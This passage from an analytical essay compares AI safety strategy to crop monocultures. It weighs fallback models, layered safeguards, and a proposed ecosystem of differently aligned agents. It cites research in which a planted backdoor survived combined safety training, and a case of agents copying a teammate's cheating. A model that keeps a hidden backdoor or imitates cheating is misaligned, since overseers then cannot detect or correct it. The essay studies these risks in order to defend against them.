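A funder can estimate c fairly cheaply by collecting known failures of the dominant method and running the distinct method on them. Shared incident reports would supply the cases. If the distinct method misses 30 out of 100, c probably lies between 21 and 39 percent, which is just good enough to justify the grant in this example. But the estimate covers only failures already seen, and a new condition could defeat both methods.

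### A fallback that lacks the same flaw

The AI counterpart of the seed companies' normal-cytoplasm lines seems to be a second model that can take over if a company has to withdraw its main one. The previous version is the obvious candidate because the company already has it and customers already know it. But if the company post-trained both versions in the same way, they could share the same flaw, as two T-cytoplasm hybrids would. A model with the same base but different post-training might be a better fallback, provided that the flaw did not come from the base model.

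The company would have to test the fallback on the failures that might force a switch, and rehearse the switch, as Panama rehearsed its response to the banana fungus TR4. Computing capacity could be the largest cost. If a safer fallback needs three times as much computing for each answer, the same chips can serve only a third as many requests. The company would then have to buy spare capacity or decide beforehand which users to serve first, such as whether to put hospitals ahead of people drafting emails.

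Withdrawal could fail even if the fallback works. Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, so withdrawing it from customers would not be enough. The company also needs to decide in advance what would trigger a withdrawal. The disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the July models suggests that people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they have the same evidence. A company with a profitable product will be tempted to wait for clearer evidence, as the banana companies waited to give up Gros Michel.

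### Mixing methods within one system

Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both endorsed defence in depth, so developers already accept the case for several layers. The difficulty is choosing layers that differ in the right way. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model and could not reliably remove it, even by combining human feedback, training on examples of good answers, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Each of these methods corrects behaviour that shows up in training, but a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

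A useful extra layer would therefore work differently, for example by inspecting the model's internal activity. Scientist AI might also serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of an ordinary AI agent. The method could then be used before anyone builds a Scientist AI capable enough to replace commercial models.

Extra layers cost money. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in ordinary software, each additional version of a program needs its own validation, maintenance and deployment. AI can now write the versions cheaply, but somebody still has to test whether they fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this and applies it to 224 programming problems, twelve models and five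 programming languages. Safety researchers could copy the approach, though a wrong output from a program is much easier to recognise than a deceptive answer.

### An ecosystem of differing AI systems

A more radical proposal is to mix the AI systems themselves. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI. They base this on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, and argue that such an AI inherits this unpredictability. They propose building agents with deliberately different aims, such as maximising welfare, following rules or seeking truth. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares the result to a natural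 ecosystem, in which no system dominates and others counterbalance one that turns harmful.

To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates among AI models in two setups and analysed 1,029 comments. In one setup, a human expert in AI ethics tried to unsettle commercial models. In the other, two openly available models played contrarians against other open models. The researchers tracked the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of each comment, and counted a sharp change in all three together as a change of opinion. The open models changed their opinions often and explored a wider range of views, while the commercial models rarely changed theirs. The researchers interpret the open models' behaviour as a sign of resilience.

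This interpretation is doubtful. The experiment measured changes of opinion and did not show one system preventing another from doing harm. A model that a contrarian can easily sway may be easy to corrupt, like the agents in Vaid's experiments that copied a teammate's cheating. In a rice mixture, by contrast, the plants that do not catch the disease protect their neighbours. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves write that divergence "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

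The comparison also varied both the models and the provocateurs, because the commercial models faced a human and the open models faced AIs. King's College London says that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already off course. That may be true, but the comparison did not test this, because the provocateurs tried to push models towards extreme positions rather than correct them.

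The mathematical argument is not enough to support the proposal. A proof that no method can guarantee alignment in every case does not determine how rare developers can make failures, and many safety measures are worth having without a guarantee. If the proof applies to every sufficiently general AI, it also applies to the agents that are supposed to restrain the others. As the five-developer calculation showed, a varied market is worse than a uniform one if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

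These objections do not rule out a more modest recommendation in the same paper: Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want organisations to disclose the constraints they put on their models and to avoid a monoculture in alignment strategies. Disclosure would provide part of the register. Developers could also diversify without weakening anyone's protection if all of them kept the best available safeguard and each added a different second one. This is an inference from the five-developer calculation, and it would work only if the added safeguards did not interfere with the main one.

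Replacing the best safeguard for the sake of variety is harder to justify. Suppose the best method fails in 1 percent of 3 million risky uses, causing 30,000 failures. Moving a third of those uses to a distinct method that fails 3 percent of the time raises the total to 50,000. The 20,000 extra failures would happen regularly, in exchange for protection against a joint failure that may never happen. A sensible compromise, taken from the fertiliser study, is to spread use only among models that perform within a set limit of the best. In the study's simulations, this could lower the total modelled loss, but the advantage disappeared when the models' errors depended too much on one another.
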